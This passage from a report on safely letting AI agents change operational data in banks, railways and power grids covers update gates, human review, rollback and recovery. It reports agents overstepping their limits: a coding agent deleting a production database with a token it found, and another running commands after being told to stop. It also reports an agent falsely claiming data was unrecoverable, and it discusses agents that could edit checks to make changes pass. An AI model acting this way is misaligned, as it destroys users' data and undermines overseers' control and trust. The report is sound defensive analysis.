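According to the replay, the new rule would stop 200 more frauds and delay 6,000 more honest payments, or 30 delayed payments for each extra fraud stopped. Someone with authority over the rule has to decide whether that trade-off is worth it.

The numbers are also probably too favourable. Thieves who learn of the new threshold can send $1,900 at a time, which no past record would show. Frauds that customers have not yet reported count as honest payments. If the bank blocked a payment outright, it may never have learned whether the payment was fraudulent.

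A subtler mistake is to let the rule use information that arrived later, such as a fraud marker staff added to the account a week after the payment. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta avoids this when it replays old computer faults through an AI system that looks for their causes. The system receives the original alert and the tool responses saved at the time, but not the later report explaining what went wrong.

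### Checking signalling data against safety rules

Software can check a railway's speed limits against a rule without past data. At a level crossing where people must look for trains themselves, the warning time is the distance they can see along the track divided by the train's speed. With a view of 150 metres, a 30 km/h limit gives 18 seconds. If people need 15 seconds to cross safely, the limit passes. If an agent proposed raising the limit to 50 km/h, the warning time would fall to about 11 seconds, and the software would reject the change.

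The agent might have a good reason for the proposal, such as a report that a crew had cut back the bushes. With a view of 220 metres, a speed of 50 km/h would give almost 16 seconds and pass the test. The distance has to come from a survey, because an agent that could edit it could make any speed pass.

This check should go through a list of crossings rather than a list of speed restrictions, because a program can't examine a restriction that is missing from the list. When the Cambrian lines lost all seven temporary restrictions, a program that checked every crossing would have found seven without the limit they needed. The check covers only the stored data, so staff still have to confirm that the trains receive it.

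### Simulating the loss of a line, and a trap

The natural test for a change to a power line's limit is contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of each line in turn. But if the program uses line A's edited limit of 460 MW, it will accept the 444 MW that line A would carry after line B fails, even if the edit is wrong.

Repeating the simulation under different conditions would not catch a wrong limit, because every run uses the same limit. The check needs a rating from an independent source, such as an engineer's calculation from the conductor's specifications, kept in a system the agent cannot edit. If that rating is 400 MW, the simulation shows an overload and the gate rejects the change.

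An easy way to notice the trap is to run the simulation with both the old limit and the new one. If the plan fails at 400 MW and passes at 460 MW, it looks safe only because of the edit. This does not prove the edit wrong, since a genuine upgrade to line A would produce the same result, but it is a reason for the reviewer to verify the 460 MW limit itself.

A rating in a second database is not independent if that database copies the knowledge base every night, because both would contain 460 MW by the next morning. CrowdStrike's validator failed in the same way, because it used the same wrong field count as the faulty update. Independent ratings can also be wrong for other reasons, as FirstEnergy's were when the wind dropped.

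### A statistical gate for an agent's updates

Some changes have no single right value to look up. A bank's agent might rewrite the procedure it follows when it reviews held payments, and the bank would want to know whether the new procedure leads to better decisions overall. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a gate for such updates, which works as follows:

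1. Freeze the update, so that the agent cannot adjust it during the test.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same fresh cases, score each result from 0 to 1, and take the average difference, d.
3. On a separate set of fresh cases, measure how much more the everyday scorer favours the update than a trusted evaluation does. Call this average bias b. The everyday scorer might be an AI model and the trusted evaluation a panel of experts.
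4. Subtract the bias from the improvement, along with an allowance for chance in each measurement.
5. Accept the update only if the result is large enough and the update also passes every fixed rule, such as limits on permissions.
6. Try the update in a small part of the live service before adopting it.

Step 4 gives a cautious estimate of the improvement:

L = d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − b − √(8 ln(1/e) / m)

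Here n is the number of cases in step 2, m is the number in step 3, and e is the allowed chance of error for each measurement. At least one main goal must improve by a margin fixed in advance. For everything else the bank wants to protect, L must show that any loss is smaller than a fixed tolerance.

With 5,000 cases in each set and e at about 0.5%, the two allowances for chance are 0.046 and 0.092. Subtracting both from an observed improvement of 0.25 leaves an improvement of at least 0.11 if there is no measured bias, so the update passes when the required improvement is 0.05. If the scorer is too generous by 0.10, that minimum drops to 0.01 and the update fails.

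An agent that keeps proposing updates will eventually produce a bad one that does well by luck. Lonkar allows for this by making e smaller each time:

e = 3α / (π² j² R)

The letter j numbers the updates, R is the number of tests each update must pass, and α is the total chance of error the company accepts. Because the terms 1/j² add up to π²/6, the error allowances for all tests on all updates total at most α, however many updates the agent proposes. With α at 5%, the chance that the gate ever accepts an update that fails the requirements is at most 5%.

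The gate compares an update's protected abilities with those of a fixed earlier version, not the latest one. Otherwise, ten updates could each lose two percentage points, for a total loss of 20. The company may replace the fixed version only after a separate test, and the losses it tolerates at each replacement add up.

The guarantee holds only if the cases are independent, which a thousand payments from one gang of thieves would not be. The cases must also resemble those the agent will meet, the two sets must come from the same mix of cases, and the trusted evaluation must measure what the company cares about.

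### What the gate costs

Lonkar tested the gate in computer simulations and reports no test on a working agent. Each simulated campaign had ten updates, each equally likely to be good or harmful. Good updates raised the true score by 0.25, and harmful ones lowered it by 0.10. The table gives results for 3,000 campaigns at each level of bias, with 5,000 cases in each set.

| Scorer's bias towards updates | Good updates accepted | Campaigns that accepted a harmful update | The same, without correcting for bias |
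|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 76.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 65.7% | 0 | 2,997 |

The gate blocked every harmful update, but it also blocked between 24% and 47% of the good ones. With 20,000 cases in each set, it blocked no good updates. The simpler gate without the correction accepted every good update throughout and was just as safe until the bias became large.

The exact percentages are puzzling because the gate subtracts whatever bias it measures, so by its formula it should accept about two-thirds of good updates at all three levels. The formula is consistent with the broad finding that the gate rejects many good updates when there are few cases.

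A second simulation broke one of the assumptions by setting the scorer's bias to 0.25 in the main test but only 0.05 in the cases used to measure it. The gate accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns. A bank could make the same mistake if it measured its AI scorer's bias on simple payments and then used the scorer on complicated ones.

The number of cases may rule the method out for many companies. In Lonkar's planning example, each test needs 84,564 cases to be nearly sure of accepting a first update that beats the requirement by 0.10. By the hundredth update, this rises to 231,929. The trusted evaluation must score most of these cases. If experts spent a minute on each one they scored, the first update alone would take more than 1,100 hours per test. A railway with 300 signalling faults a year would need about 280 years to collect 84,564 cases. The formulas are deliberately cautious,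 and Lonkar notes that other statistical methods could need fewer cases.

### Why rare harms resist testing

The limit of about 3/n on an agent's error rate after n error-free changes applies to test results too. It follows from the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if a share p of cases fail. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record cannot rule out at 95% confidence. For 300 trials:

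(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below about 1%, which at CommBank could still mean 200,000 affected payments a day. A fault affecting one payment in 10,000 would go undetected in 300 random trials 97% of the time. Ruling out a fault that rare, with the same confidence as the 1% limit, would take about 30,000 clean trials.

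Deliberate tests can do better than random ones. A grid operator can use software to simulate the loss of each line in turn, which takes 500 simulations for a grid of 500 lines, instead of waiting for a particular line to fail by chance. Testing every combination of two lines would take about 125,000 simulations, and every combination of three would take almost 21 million. Such combined failures do happen. In Ohio in 2003, three major lines failed within 36 minutes. The simulations also cover only the causes and limits included in the model.

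A second difficulty is that a new procedure could improve thousands of ordinary decisions, cause one collision, and still have a better average score. Lonkar recommends separate, absolute rules for disasters like this. The minimum warning time at a level crossing is one such rule, and improvements elsewhere should not excuse breaking it.

### Staged rollout

A staged rollout applies a change to a small part of the system first and widens it only if the results are good. A bank could try a new fraud rule on 1% of its payments. At CommBank, a fault affecting one payment in 10,000 would then hit about 20 customers a day instead of 2,000. The 1% should resemble the rest of the payments; a trial on employees' accounts, for example, might include few large payments to new payees.

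Lonkar advises deciding, before a trial begins, what its limits are, which conditions will stop it and who can stop it. The agent must not alter the change during the trial, because the company would then be watching a version it had not tested. Staff should also not check the results every day and expand the rollout after the first good day, since a good day will eventually come by chance.

Some entries are harder to apply to only a small share of cases. Line A, for example, cannot have a limit of 460 MW for 1% of its flow. An operator can instead run the new entry in shadow mode, calculating what it would have changed without acting on it. A month in shadow mode would show which schedules the higher limit would allow, but not whether line A can carry 460 MW, because the line would never carry that much during the trial.

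### Approval by the people who own the service

In Diviner, Meta's fault-finding system, the engineers responsible for a service make the final decision on each change that concerns it. These service owners, as Ghosh and colleagues call them, also write the checks and procedures that Diviner's agents follow. Every item in the knowledge base has an owner, a version and a stated scope. The agents investigate faults but cannot publish changes to these items.

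After a fault, an AI judge compares the agents' investigation with what the human responders concluded. When the same weakness recurs, software drafts the smallest change that might fix it, such as an extra step in one check. It then replays past faults with the old and new versions, using the same saved data for both. If the new version helps without making other results noticeably worse, the owner receives the exact differences, the faults that prompted the change and the replay results. The owner can approve, revise or reject the change.

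The process has run more than 100 times and proposed about 30 new checks. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them, not counting drafts that had failed earlier tests. The high acceptance rate could reflect good filtering, lenient owners or both.

Updated checks scored 20–40% higher on quality, and the system's rate of pointing investigators in a useful direction rose by about 5%. Ghosh and colleagues say these early comparisons do not prove that the updates improve later investigations. Few faults had occurred since the changes, and the mix of faults may have shifted. Testing the old and new versions on later faults that were not used to make the updates would give stronger evidence. Replay cannot reproduce live conditions such as changed permissions or overloaded systems.

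The owners' knowledge seems to matter. In groups of services whose experts had written checks for Diviner, incidents handled with it took about 52% less time from detection to repair or workaround. In groups without such checks, the reduction was between zero and 10%. Meta did not assign services to these groups at random, so differences in staff or faults may explain part of the gap.

Diviner's rules require it to record whether a search found nothing or failed to run, which would be useful to any reviewer. FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms because their alarm software had stopped, so an owner who reads "no alarms found" needs to know whether the search ran.

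### What reviewers miss

People approve many changes that they should reject. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

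Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems, and an edit from 400 to 460 MW does not appear to be any of these.

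In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software jobs to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these overreaching actions.

A second group could write standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions that reached them, so fatigue from too many requests cannot fully explain poor approvals. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which requests they saw.

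A wrong entry in a knowledge base is more like a subtle error than a dangerous command, and subtle errors are harder to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote small programs with an agent that sometimes made a mistake the automatic checks did not detect. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 mistakes. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

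People who found a mistake had spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the mistakes, and beginners fixed 17%. A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes in the task right after a visible failure and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these groups are small.

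Automation bias is the habit of accepting a computer's suggestion despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced radiologists' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

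*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, and several of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the result. A grid engineer checking a familiar line may well do better than Anthropic's testers. But the radiologists showed the bias even though they were experts reading mammograms, so expertise alone is not enough protection.

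People also correct fewer errors when correcting takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment that showed this effect in 2,784 people given suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. A form that lets reviewers approve a change with one click but requires a written explanation to reject it therefore favours approval.

A long run of approvals is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. A company that gives agents more autonomy partly because people rarely overrule them should first find out how carefully those people review the agents' requests.

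### What to put on the approval screen

Reviewers do better when they can see what a change would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make the change's effect clear, with some reports involving both.

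Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half the requests broke a limit that the user had set, often in a way that only the agent's earlier steps revealed. In one request, an agent asked for permission to send an approved recipient a harmless-looking file that it had built from forbidden data.

| What the screen displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
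|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Whether arranging that information helped further is uncertain, because the range around the estimated difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either of the last two screens.

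The approval request for line A should include more than "Set limit to 460 MW." A better request would read, "This change raises line A's limit from 400 to 460 MW. The source is a repair note that does not name the line. If line B fails, line A will carry 444 MW, which is above the old limit." This information should come from the database and the simulation, not from the agent's account, because an agent that has misread the note will describe its edit as correct.

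Presenting related edits as one plan may also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, so the difference does not measure how many errors people catch.

### Second reviewers, planted errors and review by risk

Kang and colleagues require a second reviewer for high-impact actions. How much this helps depends on whether the second reviewer checks the change independently. If each reviewer catches 40% of errors, two independent reviewers together catch 64%, because both miss only 36% (0.6 × 0.6). If the second simply trusts the first, together they still catch only 40%.

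Hospitals have long had nurses double-check medicines. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a study that recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a later systematic review that found too little evidence to say double-checking lowers error rates. One reason may be that the second nurse often confirms the first one's answer instead of working it out independently, as *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* explains. A second engineer should therefore look up line A's rating before seeing the proposed value.

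The second reviewer could also be an AI model. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93. In all seven errors they missed, Litvak had deleted information. For a knowledge base, this suggests using several different models to look for wrong values and a fixed list of required items to look for missing ones. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would take up reviewers' time.

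Planted errors can also keep people alert. When real errors are rare, people miss a larger share of them, and making people wait before answering does not prevent this. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. When the researchers added displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, students found more of the Ts in the original displays, and false alarms remained rare.

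The benefit was mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones, so planting misspelt names would do little to help a reviewer notice a rating assigned to the wrong line. Many airports use the method by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. A company that copied the airports would need software to stop planted edits from taking effect, even if a reviewer approved them.

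The company can also use planted errors to measure how many errors reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 45% and 74%. The company can use that range when estimating how many wrong entries are live, instead of assuming that approval works.

Reviewing changes according to their risk focuses attention on those most likely to be wrong or to do harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) points out that this works only as well as the software that sorts the changes by risk.

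*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tests a way of ranking records by how suspicious they look. In an artificial database of material properties where 15% of the records were wrong, checking the top 10% of the list found 64% of the errors, compared with about 10% expected from a random sample of the same size. The missed errors were mostly plausible values, including some that belonged to a similar material. A limit of 460 MW taken from a neighbouring power line is the same kind of error, so ranking by suspicion alone might place it low on the list.

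These remedies compete for the same staff time. If a company has 1,000 low-risk changes and time for 100 reviews, and each reviewer catches 40% of the errors they see, the choices compare as follows:

| Use of 100 reviews | Errors that reviewers see | Errors they catch |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer on 100 random changes | 10% | 4% |
| Two independent reviewers on 50 random changes | 5% | 3.2% |
| One reviewer on the 100 most suspicious changes | 64% | 25.6% |

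The last row optimistically assumes that the ranking works as well as it did in the artificial database. Some reviews should still go to randomly chosen changes, or nobody will learn what the ranking misses. But a person has to review every line rating and speed restriction, so an independent second reviewer adds protection there without leaving other ratings or restrictions unchecked.

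## Undoing a change and keeping the service running

Tests and reviewers will miss some wrong entries, so a company needs a way to undo them after they take effect. Rollback restores the knowledge base to an earlier version. It can return line A's limit from 460 to 400 MW, but it doesn't change the plans that people and programs made in the meantime. Those plans need compensating actions, which are new actions that offset effects rollback cannot undo. For example, a bank might refund a payment it should have held.

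### The order of recovery

Suppose the agent raised line A's limit at 09:00 on Monday and an engineer noticed at 09:00 on Thursday. Recovery would then go as follows:

1. Stop further writes. Withdraw the credentials of every agent that can edit line ratings or anything computed from them.
2. Switch to a trusted value, or to manual operation if there isn't one. Here the scheduling software goes back to 400 MW for all new plans.
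3. Find every derived entry and every decision that used 460 MW.
4. Restore or recompute the affected entries.
5. Compensate for what has already happened.
6. Test the agent on the case it got wrong before letting it write again.

The first step covers other agents as well as the one that made the mistake, because another agent could approve a maintenance outage using the false limit while staff are still repairing the records. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that undoing one agent's actions may require coordinating with agents that have acted since. Staff should copy the affected records before changing them, because the third step depends on the log of who changed what.

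Software that undoes an agent's actions often works in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), for example, describes a recovery manager that compensates for dependent actions before the actions they depend on. That order suits the fifth step but would be dangerous for the limit itself, because the false value came first and would be corrected last.

*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes withdrawing the bad entry and everything derived from it at the start. Software then builds replacements and publishes each one only after it passes validation and its own sources are valid. A grid can't operate without a limit in the meantime, so the second step puts a trusted value in place first.

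### Snapshots, version histories and dependency records

A snapshot is a copy of the whole knowledge base at one moment. If the operator takes one every midnight, the three most recent snapshots on Thursday morning all contain 460 MW, and the last good one dates from the start of Monday. At 200 changes a day, restoring it would discard about 675 changes, nearly all of them correct. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that a saved state can be technically intact and still contain a document that failed validation or a plan based on outdated assumptions, so the newest snapshot isn't always the right one to restore.

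A version history keeps the past values of each entry, so staff can restore line A's limit without undoing the other changes. But the engineer's limit for the whole route would still be 60 MW too high.

To find that figure, staff need a dependency record, which lists the sources behind each entry and decision. Software starts from the bad entry and collects everything that used it, then everything that used those items, and so on until it finds nothing new. This would find even a plan that used only the route limit and not line A's entry itself.

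The links have to show what an entry came from, because similarity doesn't reliably show that. *PACMI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns a hotel is sold out on a certain date. The agent should withdraw its recommendation of that hotel, but it should keep another memory that resembles the outdated one and doesn't depend on it. Similarly, line B's limit looks like line A's, but the mistake about line A doesn't make it wrong.

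It can help to start the search one step before the faulty entry. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) looks for the step that produced or altered the entry, then follows explicit links from that step to later items. It doesn't treat an item as affected just because it came later. For line A, the search would start from the agent's misreading of the repair note, which may also have led it to record that line A had been repaired. The search might also show that an update is missing, because the note was about line B. Rolling back the change to line A won't add that update.

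Recomputing a derived entry is easy when ordinary code produced it, because the code gives the same answer for the same inputs. If a language model wrote the entry, a second attempt may come out differently, so staff should check it like any new proposal. *MemShift* (2026) uses only three recorded facts to identify a derived entry that is out of date: how many events its sources contained, which version of the definition it used, and who or what wrote it.

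Records will often be incomplete. *REVISE* (2026) describes software that normally recomputes only the affected part of an agent's work. When it can't tell what depended on what, it recomputes more, up to a full restart. If the agent that plans outages kept no record of the limits it used, staff should recheck every outage it has approved since Monday at 09:00.

### Rechecking 72 hourly plans

Suppose the scheduling software makes one plan every hour, for the same hour of the following day. An error that lasts 72 hours then affects 72 plans. By Thursday at 09:00, the grid has already run on 48 of them, and 24 are still to come. Staff should start with the plan for the next hour.

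A plan that used the false limit isn't necessarily unsafe. The check is to put 400 MW back in and simulate the loss of line B again, with 60% of its flow moving to A:

| Planned flow on A | Planned flow on B | Flow on A if B fails | Result with the 400 MW limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 MW | 200 MW | 240 + 120 = 360 MW | Keep the plan |
| 300 MW | 240 MW | 300 + 144 = 444 MW | Make a new plan |

Staff need the measured flows for the past 48 hours. If line A never carried more than 400 MW, there is no overload damage to repair, although customers were at greater risk of losing power than anyone knew. If it did, engineers should inspect the conductors.

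The number of decisions to recheck is the number made per hour multiplied by the hours until someone notices the error. If the software made a plan every five minutes and the error went unnoticed for 72 hours, there would be 864 plans to recheck. CommBank would handle about 60 million payments in that time, but software could pick out the ones that a wrong rule would have treated differently. If the threshold for holding first payments had risen from $5,000 to $50,000, only first payments between those amounts would need rechecking.

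Companies commonly set two recovery targets: how long a service may be interrupted and how much recent data may be lost. Ding and colleagues found neither target in research on agents with lasting memory, and barely any consideration of rollback across several agents. For the hourly schedule, the limit on interruption is more or less fixed, because the next plan is due within an hour.

### What a recovery package holds

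Lonkar recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure instead of an informal instruction to bring back the old prompt. The proposed recovery package is for updates to an agent, such as a new procedure for reviewing held payments:

| Item | Why staff need it |
|---|---|
| The previous configuration | To put back the old instructions, tools and rules |
| Notes on memory formats | The old version may be unable to read entries in the new format |
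| Versions of tools and interfaces | An old procedure may call a tool that has since changed |
| Feature flags | The switches for each function must match the restored version |
| Routing state | To send requests back to the version that should handle them |
| Migration steps | To restore service in the right order |
| A memory snapshot or a reversible conversion | To undo changes the update made to stored entries |
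| Compensating transactions and an incident process | To deal with changes in outside systems |

Lonkar also recommends identifying irreversible effects before switching the update on, and controlling them more strictly. Neither the package nor Lonkar's gate has been tested on a working agent. However, Knight's 2012 rollback made things worse because the flag was still set to "yes", which shows why the package should include feature flags. For an operational knowledge base, it should also include the dependency record and a trusted copy of the hard limits.

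### Systems that give agents an undo function

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that tools for undoing an agent's actions should exist outside the agent. It cites a 2024 system by Patil and colleagues as one method. Unlike a shared communication standard, such a tool is useful even if few other companies adopt it.

*Planarian*, one of several successors that appeared in 2026, places a program between the agent and remote services. Before forwarding a request, the program works out a compensating action, which it stores in an undo log once the request succeeds. Rollback restores a snapshot of the agent's local files and runs the stored actions in reverse order. Engineers must write separate compensation rules for each service.

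*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares Planarian with other recent systems. Cordon, one of these, holds an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing them, which leaves less to undo. None of the systems removes the need to deal with effects that have already reached an outside service.

Restoring an agent can cause new harm. If a bank's agent sends a refund and staff then restore the agent to a point before the refund, it may have no record of the payment and send it again. The comparison cites a security analysis of five agent frameworks that demonstrated such a double payment.

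The same confusion can arise without a rollback when a reply gets lost. For example, an agent requests a payment, the bank's server makes it, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this fault in 12 tasks, including a wire transfer and a database change. Each task was run with and without the fault from the same random starting point. Agents completed 83.5% of the 2,880 fault-free runs. In the matching runs with the fault, they recovered correctly 46.7% of the time.

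| Recovery method | Correct recovery | Runs with a duplicated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Try again, up to three times | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Attach an idempotency key | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Keep a local journal of actions | 43.9% | 51.7% |

An idempotency key is a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The keys worked perfectly where servers supported them, but that was only three of the 12 tasks. On one of these, the wire transfer, correct recovery rose from 65% to 100%. The overall gain was too uneven to be statistically reliable. The local journal hardly helped, because it couldn't show whether the remote server had acted.

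The main experiment used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, so the percentages are a poor guide to how leading models perform. Commercial models also showed a gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites the LIMBO benchmark, in which leading models duplicated a write in 56–74% of test episodes.

Three of the tasks in UndoBench never produced duplicates, either because repeating the action overwrote the same value or because the database rejected a second copy. An agent correcting line A's limit should therefore send "set to 400 MW", which is harmless if repeated, rather than "lower by 60 MW", which would leave the limit at 340 MW if sent twice.

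Recovery from planted entries is harder to automate. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test that put 30 malicious entries into an agent's memory and compared seven ways of cleaning it. The score rewarded removing bad entries, keeping good ones and preventing the bad ones from coming back, so doing nothing and erasing everything both scored zero. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. No automatic method that left the rest of the memory intact could remove an instruction embedded in a genuine entry from a trusted source, because deleting the entry would also delete the true fact it contained. *memorywire* proposes setting such entries aside for a person to review.

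### PocketOS and backups within an agent's reach

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. The founder, Crane, described the damage the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, a cloud provider unconnected with trains, hosted the database and gave its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

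The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. During routine work in a test environment, it found a mismatch in login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file it found an access token that Crane had created for managing web addresses. The token also had authority over the whole account, so a single request deleted the live database in nine seconds.

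The ordinary backups disappeared with it because they were in the same volume. Railway had warned in its documentation that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. The restored database also no longer matched the payment company's records, so people who had signed up in the previous three months were still being charged even though their accounts no longer existed in the database.

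Railway also kept disaster backups at another site and had recovered the data by 27 April (Tom's Hardware, 2026). According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Crane maintains that the provider offered no way to limit a token's permissions, but Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed and that the process made it hard to see which to choose.

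PocketOS recovered using a copy that the agent's token could not destroy. A grid operator should likewise keep old line ratings where the agent that edits ratings has no access, because an agent that can erase the version history could make its own mistake permanent.

Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the interface the agent used did not. The company has since added the delay to that interface, including for backups. The delay works for a missing database, which people notice at once, but it would have expired a day before anyone noticed the error in line A's limit. Old values need to be kept for longer than errors in that kind of entry usually go unnoticed, which for line ratings could be months.

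An agent is also a poor judge of whether recovery is possible. When a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a database in July 2025, it told the user that nobody could restore the data, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, but saved checkpoints did restore it. Withdrawing an agent's credentials is a more dependable way to stop it than telling it to stop. Crane recounts an earlier case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands.

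### What nobody can undo in each sector

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* proposes sorting actions in advance by whether a later action can offset them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. In banking, rail and power, a mistake can move from one group to another over time.

| Wrong entry | What staff can still do | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
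| Bank: threshold raised to $50,000 | Stop payments that have not left, ask other banks to return money, refund victims | A thief's withdrawal after the payment has settled |
| Rail: 30 km/h limit deleted | Warn drivers, slow the next trains, confirm that the limit reaches them | A train's passage over the crossing at 80 km/h, and any injury |
| Power: line A's limit raised to 460 MW | Replan future hours, inspect the line, restore supply | Power already delivered, and hours customers spent without it |

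Of the three sectors, banks can compensate for harm most easily, because they can repay lost money. But a manager at the software company Rubrik told IT Brew that one-way transactions such as bank transfers are harder to undo, as is anything outside a company's own systems.

On the railway, most of the recovery effort goes into protecting the next train. If nobody was on the crossing when the fast train passed, there is nothing to compensate for, but the restriction must still be restored before another train arrives. The grid is similar as long as line B stays in service, because nobody has lost power yet.

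### Restarting the agent

Before the agent gets its write access back, staff should test it on a copy of the knowledge base, using the original repair note and similar notes about other lines. For the original note, it should choose line B or ask which line the crew meant. It can then return at the "propose" level, even if it previously applied changes itself.

Staff also have to decide what the agent should remember. Restoring its memory to Sunday removes the false belief about line A, but also any lesson from the mistake. If they leave its memory alone, a note such as "line A repaired, limit 460 MW" could bring the error back. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) treats this decision as separate from choosing where to resume, and criticises an earlier system for keeping notes through a rollback without explicitly checking whether they were still valid. Staff should keep any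 correction from an engineer when they roll back, but discard the agent's own conclusions from the bad period.

Relying on the agent to notice the next mistake would be unwise. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible.

### Manual operation and the people it needs

While staff trace and repair entries, trains still have to run and grid operators still need a plan for the next hour. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study of AI in US critical infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace human labour gradually. They argue that this will increase dependence on AI and leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in time or reverse course. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, Price (2026) argues that training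 and careers in essential work could collapse if employers assume automation is permanent. Price proposes a reserve of people who can still do the work.

In some past failures, manual work helped restore service or keep it running. On the Cambrian lines, staff had to type in the speed restrictions by hand before normal service could resume. PocketOS's customers kept operating because people could piece bookings together from other records. But people also made mistakes during recovery. MISO's analyst forgot to switch the automatic runs back on, and Knight's staff spread the fault to seven more servers.

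These emergencies show that manual recovery was already slow and fallible. None of the organisations had reduced its staff because of AI, so the cases can't show that dependence on AI makes recovery worse. To test that, a company would have to run the same recovery exercise before and after adopting agents and compare the results.

The argument also applies more to some operations than to others. No bank could keep enough staff to check 20 million payments a day by hand, so its realistic fallback is the last approved set of fraud rules running in ordinary software, with staff deciding which payments to release. People can do outage planning by hand, as analysts did before agents took over the work. California ISO's 40 hours of review for each day of outages would occupy five people for eight hours each. If an operator with that workload had cut its team to two, they could finish only 40%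 of the reviews in a day without the agents.

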